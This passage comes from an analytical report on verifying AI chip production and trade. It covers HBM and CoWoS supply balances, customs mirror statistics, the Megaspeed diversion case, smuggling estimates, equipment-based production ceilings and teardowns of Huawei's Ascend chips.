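The 36 per cent share was not unusual. The four designers used only 64 to 68 per cent of HBM in each quarter of 2024, which left about a third of the supply without a known buyer. The build-up appears in the residual's dollar value but not in its percentage share. The residual rose from about $1.6–1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, then fell to $940 million in the first quarter of 2025, after the controls began.

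The stockpile of seven million stacks is enough for 1.75 million Ascend 910B chips, more than twice the highest estimate of Huawei's output in 2025. A manufacturer could use this memory long after it was sold, and a balance for the later year would not include it. States would therefore have to declare existing memory stocks when an agreement began, as well as new production.

The CoWoS residual for early 2025, for example, meant very little. The four designers appeared to use 99 per cent of first-quarter capacity, which left about 1,300 wafers. But estimates of that capacity range from about 120,000 to 137,000 wafers, a gap many times the residual. Many of the written-down H20s also went through packaging around then, and moving their assumed dates by a few weeks could turn the small surplus into a shortage.

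Epoch AI tested this by running its model 10,000 times, each time choosing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. In many runs, the four designers used more CoWoS in that quarter than TSMC could supply. Such a shortage shows that some inputs are wrong, but not which ones.

Inventory also complicates the HBM estimate for the end of 2025. The four designers appeared to use 97 per cent of supply in the fourth quarter, which left roughly $340 million of HBM. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Nvidia's raw materials included between $0.8 billion and $2.1 billion of HBM, and Nvidia probably bought most of it that quarter. An analyst would need to know how much HBM Nvidia held in stock before interpreting the $340 million.

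Yearly residuals are more reliable than quarterly ones, because an error that moves chips from one quarter to the next usually doesn't change the year's total. For 2025, the four designers' use exceeded the supply of CoWoS in almost none of the runs and the supply of HBM in about 5 per cent. So some of both was probably left over that year, though nobody outside the companies can say how much of it other designers used. Epoch AI does not track chips from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei or Cambricon, among others.

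### A gap in TSMC's revenue

TSMC's figure for AI chips does not fit this balance very well. TSMC said AI accelerators made up a "high-teens" share of its 2025 revenue, which comes to $20.7 billion at 17 per cent and $23.2 billion at 19 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $7.0 billion on logic wafers and $8.3 billion on CoWoS, a total of $15.3 billion.

Some of the gap arises because TSMC's figure includes AI chips from every designer. If other designers used all the remaining CoWoS capacity and spent on logic in the same proportion, Epoch AI's total would rise to $17.6 billion. TSMC may also count packaging other than CoWoS. Counting all $12.2 billion of its advanced packaging revenue as AI work would raise the total to $20.2 billion.

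| | If "high-teens" is 17% | If "high-teens" is 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Original gap | $5.4bn | $7.9bn |
| After adding other designers | $3.1bn | $5.6bn |
| After also counting all advanced packaging | $0.5bn | $3.0bn |

Differences in definition could therefore explain about 90 per cent of the gap in one case and 60 per cent in the other. Both figures are upper limits, because some CoWoS capacity was unused and some advanced packaging went into phones.

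Prices may explain part of the rest. Epoch AI calculates spending using about $19,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for the whole 5 nm family, but elsewhere it estimates $20,000 for 3 nm and $18,500 for 4 nm. Using the higher prices would add at most about $0.4 billion. TSMC's figure also includes memory controllers, which Epoch AI leaves out, but TSMC does not publish the revenue from them. Accounting for timing probably widens the gap. Epoch AI counts packages when they enter the line, and if TSMC is paid only when they leave it, TSMC's revenue in a year of rapid growth should be lower than Epoch AI's estimate, not higher.

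Epoch AI could also have counted too few chips, but closing the original gap with extra chips alone would take 35 to 50 per cent more of them. The four designers already used about 90 per cent of the HBM supply, which left enough memory for only about 11 per cent more chips. Missing chips therefore cannot be the main explanation unless the HBM estimate is also much too low.

### How much the agreement with other analysts is worth

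Most of Epoch AI's estimates are close to those of banks and research firms.

| | Epoch AI | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
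| Nvidia's share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| Google's share of HBM, 2025 | 8% | 9% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of HBM, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |
| Amazon's share of HBM, 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) |

Epoch AI and TrendForce estimate similar HBM shares, but Epoch AI's add up to 90 per cent and TrendForce's to 95 per cent, leaving residuals of 10 and 5 per cent. This difference is serious for someone looking for undeclared chips, because in a $35 billion market it amounts to $1.75 billion, enough to buy the memory for about 400,000 B300s.

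Some of the agreement also comes from analysts using the same information. Anyone estimating Nvidia's use of parts is likely to start with its reported revenue and the published specifications of its chips. Comparing shares also hides some errors. If every analyst assumes too high a price for memory, the total will be wrong, but each company's share will stay the same.

JP Morgan's wafer counts would be better evidence if the bank got them from equipment makers or from TSMC's order book, which outsiders cannot check. The bank's much higher figure for Google in 2024 suggests that it did not just repeat the same calculation, unless Broadcom's other customers account for the difference.

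Even independent analysts could miss a sizeable false declaration if they all trusted Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. If Nvidia had secretly made 10% more chips, it would have needed about 38,000 more wafers, less than half of the 84,000 that the four designers left unused. At the yields in the B200 example, those 38,000 wafers would produce roughly half a million chips.

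### What happens when states declare the same trade

Under a chip agreement, both sides of each transaction could report it. South Korea would declare the memory stacks it sent to Taiwan, and Taiwan would declare the stacks it received. The Chemical Weapons Convention has long worked this way for industrial chemicals that could also help to make weapons. Each year, member states tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) how much of each listed chemical they traded with each country, and its staff compare the exporter's figures with the importer's.

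The two sides usually disagree. For 2023, OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers large enough to require declaration and found discrepancies in 567 of them (70 per cent), which involved 89 states. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives almost the same figures for 2019, with discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers.

The gap between the two declarations counts as a discrepancy only if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes for the most widely traded group of chemicals and as little as 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled chemical in the other group.

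The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists mostly mundane causes of discrepancies. Officials can confuse kilograms with tonnes, or read "1,500" as one and a half in one country and fifteen hundred in another. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years. Exporters sometimes name a country that the goods only passed through, and governments may not know what moves through their free ports.

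States also apply different rules. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture while the importer declares its two ingredients separately, at 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals match, but the comparison produces three discrepancies. The OPCW reviewed the discrepancies from 2015 and found that differences in national rules and data collection were the most common causes (*Survey on the Implementation of National Measures*, 2017).

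Chip declarations could easily go wrong in the same ways. One state might count dies and another packages, or a shipment of memory might leave one country in December and reach another in January. Because eight to ten weeks separate parts from finished chips, many more items would straddle two years than in the chemical trade. The parties could prevent some of these discrepancies by agreeing on units, dates and how to treat goods in transit before the first declarations were due.

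Even so, some discrepancies would remain. The OPCW's reply form has an option for states that have rechecked their records and found no error, which leaves both declarations unchanged. If the declarations disagreed for seven in ten chip transfers, inspectors could not treat each disagreement as a sign of cheating, and a cheating state could blame clerical error.

Inspectors who keep following up inconsistencies can still expose a false declaration. From 2014, OPCW staff questioned Syria about gaps in its chemical weapons declaration. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six chemical agents that it had left out. But by the end of 2024, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised.

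## Checking against customs records and equipment shipments

When Taiwan exports a server to Malaysia, customs officials in both countries record it, so Malaysia's records can help test a declaration by Taiwan. The main weakness of customs records is that their categories are too broad to separate AI chips from other electronics, so an analyst has to infer the number of chips from prices and descriptions.

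An analyst who knows which equipment shipments a country has received can estimate the most wafers it could produce, because a factory cannot make more wafers than its machines can process.

### What customs data record

A customs declaration normally gives a tariff code, a value, a weight or quantity, and a partner country. The first six digits of the code come from the Harmonized System, which the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly all trading countries use. Countries add their own digits after that, so an analyst comparing two countries can usually compare only the first six.

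| Code | Official category | AI goods it includes | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged AI chips | Phone and computer processors |
| 8542.32 | Memories | HBM stacks | Ordinary DRAM and flash memory |
| 8471.50 | Computer processing units | Many AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80, 8473.30 | Other computer units; computer parts | GPU cards and boards | Gaming cards, cases and other parts |
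| 8486.20 | Machines for making chips | Tools for advanced chips | Tools for older chips |

None of these codes is specific to AI. A single AI chip can also fall under several of them, first as a packaged processor, then as part of a circuit board, and finally inside a server. If it crosses a border at each stage, an analyst who adds up the shipments under these codes will count it three times.

A shipment's value per kilogram can help identify AI hardware. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. At about $45,000 per chip, it would be worth around $2,100 per kilogram. An ordinary $10,000 server weighing 25 kilograms would be worth $400 per kilogram. But a monthly total combines thousands of shipments, and its average value per kilogram could rise because the shipments included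 more AI servers or because memory had become more expensive.

### Official totals and shipment records

Statistics agencies publish monthly totals for each product code and partner country, usually for free and without company names. Commercial firms sell records of individual shipments, compiled from customs and shipping documents in countries that release them. These records often name the buyer and supplier and describe the goods. Coverage is uneven. For example, the United States releases cargo manifests for ships but not aircraft, and many AI servers travel by air.

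The customs code and unit price in a shipment record can reveal that the description is false. In May 2025, a company at a Shanghai data centre received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis". IBTimes UK reports that the customs code was for computing servers and that the unit price was $264,108, within the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100). At that price, the shipment contained about 42 servers, and if each had eight GPUs, they would have cost about $33,000 per GPU.

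C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 450 GPUs at $30,000 each. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), and a search for Nvidia products would miss those.

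### Comparing both sides of one trade

In the first quarter of 2025, Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. March alone accounted for almost $2 billion, more than three times February's total.

The number of GPUs that $3.6 billion would buy depends heavily on whether they were shipped on boards or in complete racks. In January 2025, a buyer agreed to pay Lenovo $55.6 million for 300 boards carrying 2,400 H100 and H200 GPUs, according to The Wire China, or about $23,200 per GPU. At that price, $3.6 billion would buy 155,000 GPUs. At $45,000 each, roughly the price per GPU in a complete Blackwell rack, it would buy 80,000.

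An analyst would next compare Taiwan's figure with Malaysia's record of the same trade. Such paired records, known as mirror statistics, can differ even when both countries report honestly, for many of the same reasons that the OPCW's paired declarations do. In the table below, only Taiwan's export total is real. The other figures are invented to illustrate the usual causes of mismatch.

| Illustrative comparison for one quarter | Value |
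|---|---|
| Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia | $3.60bn |
| Goods that left in March and arrived in April | −$0.50bn |
| Goods that left in December and arrived in January | +$0.10bn |
| Goods sent through Singapore, which Taiwan recorded as exports to Singapore | +$0.30bn |
| Freight and insurance | +$0.02bn |
| Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan | $3.52bn |

The two totals differ by only 2 per cent, but the adjustments behind them add up to $0.92 billion, the price of 20,000 to 40,000 GPUs. A close match can therefore hide large differences that cancel out. Timing matters most when trade is growing quickly.

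Re-export creates the mismatch with Singapore. Exporters usually record the last destination they know of, while importers usually record where the goods were made. According to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, Singapore's government said that companies under investigation had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia without their entering the Singapore market. Taiwan might record such a server as an export to Singapore, while Malaysia records it as an import from Taiwan.

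Import and export records can also value the same goods differently, because export values normally leave out international freight and insurance, while many countries include them in import values. The difference is small for AI hardware, which is valuable for its weight. Air freight at $10 per kilogram would add only about 0.5 per cent to the price of a GB300 rack. A larger discrepancy can arise when related companies trade with each other at below-market prices.

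Nvidia's sales by country are not a substitute for trade data, because international companies often have one office pay for equipment that goes to several countries. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek GPU smuggling probe* reports that Singapore accounted for 28 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but physical deliveries there represented less than 1 per cent.

South Korea's memory exports to Taiwan include HBM for TSMC's packages, but they are hard to use as a check on packaging because the six-digit code also covers ordinary DRAM and flash memory. The memory for 100,000 B300 chips would cost about $430 million at the earlier price of $540 per stack, with eight stacks in each chip. The rise in DRAM prices in 2026 could have added far more than that to the value of these exports without any increase in the number of HBM stacks.

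To test a production declaration, the analyst would add up the value of other countries' imports of AI hardware from the producing state and divide it by an assumed price per chip. Suppose a state declared 3 million chips and this calculation gave 3.5 million. The state might have left out half a million chips, sold old stock, or sent some chips abroad and back for assembly. The analyst might also have the price wrong. If the average import price was 17 per cent higher than assumed, the gap would disappear.

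### The Megaspeed case

Import records can also be compared with the hardware in a buyer's data centres. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Megaspeed rents out Nvidia hardware in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

Customs data from the two countries show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) attributes these figures to a Bloomberg investigation. More than half of the GPUs were Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot send to China without an American licence.

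Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's servers and racks and counted the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, according to a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That count is 50,000 GPUs, or 37 per cent, below the recorded imports.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), a later account, explains the same number differently. It says that when Nvidia told American officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. If so, at least part of the problem may be that Nvidia did not know what server makers had sold. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not independently confirm the gap.

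There are several possible explanations for the gap:

- **Storage.** Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips they held.
- **Timing.** Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. If the total of 136,000 includes them and Nvidia made its count before they arrived, they would explain about a third of the gap.
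- **Double counting.** Hardware that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and then moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import records.
- **Re-export.** Someone could have sent the chips on to another country, legally or illegally.

The November imports also raise questions about Nvidia's controls, because Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. The US Commerce Department later allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacements. But Stanciuc values the November chips at about $787 million, or $44,900 each, which is close to the price per GPU of a complete Blackwell rack, so most of them were probably not spare parts. A server maker could have supplied them without a direct sale by Nvidia.

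Nvidia's count is also open to doubt. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to Stanciuc.

Inspectors could make a more independent check by comparing the power that 136,000 GPUs would need with the capacity that Megaspeed leased. At the 1.5 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU implied by CoreWeave's disclosures, they would need about 200 to 310 megawatts. One landlord had earmarked 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed but gave it to another company, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. That capacity could have powered roughly 30,000 to 46,000 GPUs, which Megaspeed may have installed elsewhere or never bought.

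The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace restricted Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre to shipments it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. One of the companies at the site is a Megaspeed service provider, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the hardware there.

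Reuters examined 110 internal Megaspeed approvals for contracts worth $13.3 billion, nearly three times the value of the recorded imports, according to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals*. The approvals provided no evidence that the hardware had reached China. The gap between the contract and import values is a reason not to treat the value of signed contracts as the value of goods delivered.

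By December 2026, authorities had not established an export-control violation. The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and added it to a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs but has not disclosed how many it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told American senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

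Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 companies have needed one to export or re-export high-performance American chips. CNA reports that the trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary sent any abroad. Export records could confirm legal re-exports, but a smuggler would probably not declare chips accurately.

Inspectors would therefore need to find the hardware itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests estimating a running chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. But according to the same study, this method provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is where Nvidia said the missing hardware was.

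The Megaspeed gap matters less for checking how many chips a factory made. Wherever the 136,000 GPUs are now, they must have been produced, so a correct import count would set a minimum for production. If some chips crossed two borders, the analyst would first have to remove the duplicates.

### How much trade escapes the records

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

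The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with known allegations of diversion and adjusts for undetected cases. The other starts with the number of sellers in China's grey market and the number of chips each one sells.

The known allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that computing power. The alleged Super Micro plot involved servers worth $2.5 billion, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, and Megaspeed's missing chips are equivalent to another 111,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips.

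In a simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation, the assumption that matters most is how much diverted computing power has been detected. Taking the middle of those two ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces this to 153,000. It also assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of diverted computing power, which quadruples the estimate to 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this half of the estimate.

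Epoch AI says the detection rate could be from 10% to 80%. In the simplified calculation, these rates give totals of 1.53 million and 191,000, close to the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The uncertainty therefore comes mostly from the detection rate, which Epoch AI bases partly on the detection of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

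The estimate also depends on whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. If none did, the simplified total falls from 610,000 to about 435,000, because the calculation multiplies the chip count in every known case to allow for undetected ones.

The grey-market calculation gives a higher median of 700,000, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two calculations, which partly explains why the combined interval is narrower than either calculation's. The combined interval could be too narrow, because the two calculations share some evidence and their errors may not be independent. Some of the same chips may appear both in an allegation of diversion and in reports from Chinese sellers.

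CNAS had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. The agreement only modestly supports either figure, because Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on CNAS's work.

Most of these chips would still appear in some customs records. A smuggler may import a server into Malaysia legally and conceal only the next journey. Taiwan would then have recorded the export and Malaysia the import, and an analyst could still use both records to check production.

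### What equipment data show

Four main sources cover sales of chipmaking equipment:

- SEMI, the industry's international trade association, publishes sales by region.
- The Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan publishes monthly sales of Japanese equipment.
- Toolmakers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron report their revenue by region.
- China and other importers publish customs totals for chipmaking machines.

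The first three sources overlap heavily. SEMI compiles its worldwide figures from data supplied by its members and the Japanese association's, so the totals come from many of the same companies' financial records. Chinese import data are more independent because they come from the buyer's side. An analyst could compare them with exports from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, but some companies record revenue only when the customer accepts a machine, months after it crosses the border.

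Equipment spending is a poor guide to how many AI chips a country makes. SEMI put worldwide equipment sales at $117.1 billion in 2024, with $49.6 billion going to China and $16.6 billion to Taiwan. Yet Taiwan makes many more advanced chips than China does. Much of China's equipment was for older kinds of chips, and a year's purchases leave out the machines a country already had.

The number and type of machines are more informative. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners are the best example, because the company sells just a few dozen a year. The most wafers that a group of scanners can process in a year is:

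maximum wafers = scanners × wafers per hour × hours in use ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose a scanner exposes 120 wafers an hour, runs for 70 per cent of the year, and has to expose each wafer 14 times. It could complete about 53,000 wafers a year, enough for 2.2 million H100-sized dies at 42 working dies per wafer. One undeclared scanner could expose the 2,400 wafers needed for 100,000 H100s in about 17 days, though the plant would also need all the other machines used to make chips.

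A complete count of scanners can rule out very large production but not a small false declaration. Ten of these scanners could process 526,000 wafers a year. If a state declared 400,000, it could have used the remaining capacity to make 5.3 million H100-sized dies, or it could have left that capacity idle.

The maximum also depends on the other machines in the supply chain. If a country has enough scanners to make 5 million dies but enough packaging machines for only 1 million chips, it can finish at most 1 million chips at home. It could still send the other dies abroad for packaging, so the analyst should estimate separate maximums for wafers and finished chips.

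### Why the ceiling is late and loose

Engineers have to install and test a new machine before it can raise output. If installation and testing took six months, wafer production four and packaging two, a scanner delivered in January 2026 would contribute to finished chips from about January 2027. An analyst should therefore compare a declaration for 2027 with all the machines delivered by early 2026, including those already in use by then.

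This delay gives inspectors some warning of an expansion, but stockpiling makes the timing less certain. A company may buy machines before new export controls take effect and store them for years. Customs records would show a large increase in equipment imports, but production would not rise until the company installed the machines. Imports could be low by then, so the analyst has to count all earlier deliveries.

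Domestically made tools are a more serious problem because they never cross a border, especially for China, which is developing its own equipment industry. An analyst could look for imports of lenses, pumps and other components, but these also have other uses. The limit would have to include an estimate of domestically made tools, and if that estimate was too low, honestly declared production could appear physically impossible.

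Many tools can also make several kinds of chips. China's SMIC has made advanced chips without EUV scanners by using older lithography machines and exposing some layers several times. Those machines can also make phone processors and less advanced chips, so their total capacity far exceeds the number of AI wafers they process. If a plant switched a tenth of its wafers from phone processors to AI chips, its equipment imports might not change.

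## What chip teardowns show about origin

Taking a chip apart often lets a laboratory find out which factory made it, which customs records and equipment sales cannot show. In 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an AI chip that China's SMIC was supposed to be making for Huawei and found that TSMC had made the main die.

A teardown is good evidence of who made the particular chip examined. Its measurements also improve estimates of how many chips fit on a wafer, but it cannot show how many chips each supplier made.

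### How a teardown works

The laboratory first obtains a chip, usually by buying a card or server that contains one. TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its processor, Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to heise online's *Surprise*.

X-ray images show how many dies and memory stacks are inside the package. The laboratory then opens the package and measures each piece. Some pieces do no computing. The original Ascend 910 has a processor die, a die for input and output, four memory stacks and two blank "dummy" dies, according to *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* (Tom's Hardware).

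Designers often put a name on the die itself. TechInsights identifies the original 910's processor die as Hi1980-RTCV100 in its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*. The outside of a package often has a date code showing the week the chip was packaged, but the logic die inside could be years older. These outer markings are also easy to fake.

To identify the foundry, a laboratory cuts through the die and examines the edge with an electron microscope. It measures the spacing of the transistors and wires and compares the structure with chips whose maker it knows. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis opened a teardown laboratory and began with the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports a wire spacing of 32.5 nm, tighter than on Intel's newest process, although the chip's transistor density was 38 per cent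 lower. A single measurement can therefore mislead readers about how advanced a process is.

The memory dies have their own markings and layouts, which reveal the maker and the generation of HBM.

| Step | What it shows | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a sample | That the chip is in circulation | One card or server; sometimes months of searching |
| X-ray the package | Number and position of dies and stacks | Hours; the chip survives |
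| Open and measure it | Size of each die and of the package | Days; one chip |
| Read the markings | Design name, date of packaging | Hours; same chip |
| Cross-section the logic die | Manufacturing process and foundry | Days to weeks; one die, preferably two |
| Open a memory stack | Memory maker and generation | Days; one stack |

These times assume that the laboratory already has the right microscopes and reference chips. Finding a sample can take much longer than analysing it.

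### The Ascend 910B

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910, but says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American sanctions. The 910B appeared in servers as early as 2022. Observers assumed that SMIC was making it, since SMIC had copied an earlier version of TSMC's 7 nm process and was making Huawei's phone processors. Tom's Hardware published photographs of the 910B's die and said SMIC had made it. The photographs showed a layout very different from the 910's, but this does not identify the foundry because the chip's designer determines the layout.

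On 22 October 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) revealed TechInsights' finding, citing people familiar with the unpublished report. TSMC repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and said it had contacted the US Commerce Department about the matter. Huawei denied having TSMC make chips for it after the 2020 restrictions and said it had "never launched the 910B chip".

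heise online listed three possible explanations: Huawei was using dies stockpiled before the ban, TSMC was still making them, directly or for a front company, or SMIC had become better at copying TSMC. The teardown alone could not settle the matter, but TSMC's order records could. TSMC had told American officials about an order for a processor resembling the 910B, and Reuters' sources said it did so after TechInsights' discovery, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

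A week later, TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cited a Reuters report that the order had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping the dies and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

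The chairman of the House committee on China called the affair a "catastrophic failure" of export controls (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2024). In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced the Foundry Rule, which limits advanced chip orders to an approved list of customers. Some accounts report that the US government fined TSMC $1 billion, but in October 2025 Tom's Hardware still called the fine "possible".

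### The Ascend 910C

The 910C has two 910B dies in one package. On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had finished its first analyses and released them to subscribers. The findings became widely known on 3 October, when Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TSMC had made the logic dies in multiple samples and that the memory was an older generation of HBM.

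TechInsights found Samsung memory in one sample and SK Hynix memory in another, according to Investing.com's *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025). TechInsights would have missed one of these suppliers if it had opened only one sample.

Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* quotes TSMC's reply that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one, and that production and shipments had "been halted since then". GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* took this to mean that TSMC had made the dies before September 2020. That is probably a misreading, because "then" in TSMC's statement refers to October 2024. The date matters because dies made before September 2020 would have been legal stock. Finding the same design in both chips does not show when TSMC made the wafers.

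SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it complied with export rules. Both statements could be true if Huawei bought the memory through other companies. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) describe one possible route, alleging that a contractor attached Samsung memory to cheap logic dies so that Chinese companies could legally import the packages and then unsolder the memory. A teardown would identify Samsung as the maker but might not show how the memory reached Huawei.

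### How many dies Huawei obtained

Estimates of the number of dies come from officials and industry analysts, not from the teardowns. Government officials estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million and estimate that Huawei spent about $500 million on the wafers through Sophgo.

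| | CSIS | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | More than 2 million | 2.9 million |
| Chips they could make | 1 million 910Cs | 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs |
| 910Cs left if 75% survive packaging | 750,000 | About 790,000 |

The 75 per cent comes from CSIS's industry sources.

The $500 million is consistent with either estimate. If a 7 nm wafer cost $10,000, an assumed price, the money would buy 50,000 wafers, or 4 million dies at 80 per wafer. Producing 2.9 million working dies would require a yield of about 72 per cent, which is plausible for a mature process, and producing 2 million would require 50 per cent. But the spending figure is uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said he had not been able to personally validate the claim that Huawei had received over $500 million of wafers.

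### A correct total with the wrong customer

TSMC could have reported all of these wafers. They would appear in its shipments and revenue, and a Taiwanese declaration of total wafers based on its books would be accurate. But the customer record would be wrong, naming Sophgo instead of Huawei, and checking the total more carefully would not reveal that error.

The mistake would also distort an estimate of China's production. CSIS's sources say that only about 20 per cent of SMIC's 910B dies are fully functional, or 16 per wafer. An analyst who assumed that SMIC had made all 2.9 million dies would therefore count about 181,000 SMIC wafers that never existed, equal to nine months of its entire 7 nm output at CSIS's figure of 20,000 wafers a month.

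Inspectors could catch this kind of error by keeping images of every AI die design a foundry makes and comparing them with dies from finished chips. The foundry might not recognise the real customer's design on its own. heise online argued that TSMC would have recognised the 910B unless it was an extensive redesign of the 910. The die photographs suggest that it was, but they do not show what TSMC knew.

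### From measurements to volume

An analyst can estimate the number of dies on a wafer from the wafer's diameter *d* and the die's area *A*:

dies per wafer ≈ π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*)

The number of complete dies on a wafer is approximately the wafer's area divided by the area of a die, minus the incomplete dies around the edge. The 910B's die covers 665.61 square millimetres, so a 300 mm wafer holds about 106 − 26 = 80 dies, the same number that CSIS gives.

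| Area used in the calculation | Dies per wafer | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too small | 91 | +13% |
| 5% too small | 85 | +6% |
| Correct | 80 | |
| 5% too large | 76 | −6% |
| 10% too large | 72 | −11% |

The error grows if the analyst also calculates yield from die area, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose defects are scattered at random and 20 per cent of the dies work. An analyst who overestimates the die area by 5 per cent will calculate a yield of 18.5 per cent and underestimate the number of working dies by 13 per cent.

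Measuring the die itself should be much more accurate than working from a photograph of the package, where errors of 5 or 10 per cent are more likely. An error of 0.1 mm on each side of a 910B die would change the count by only about 1 per cent.

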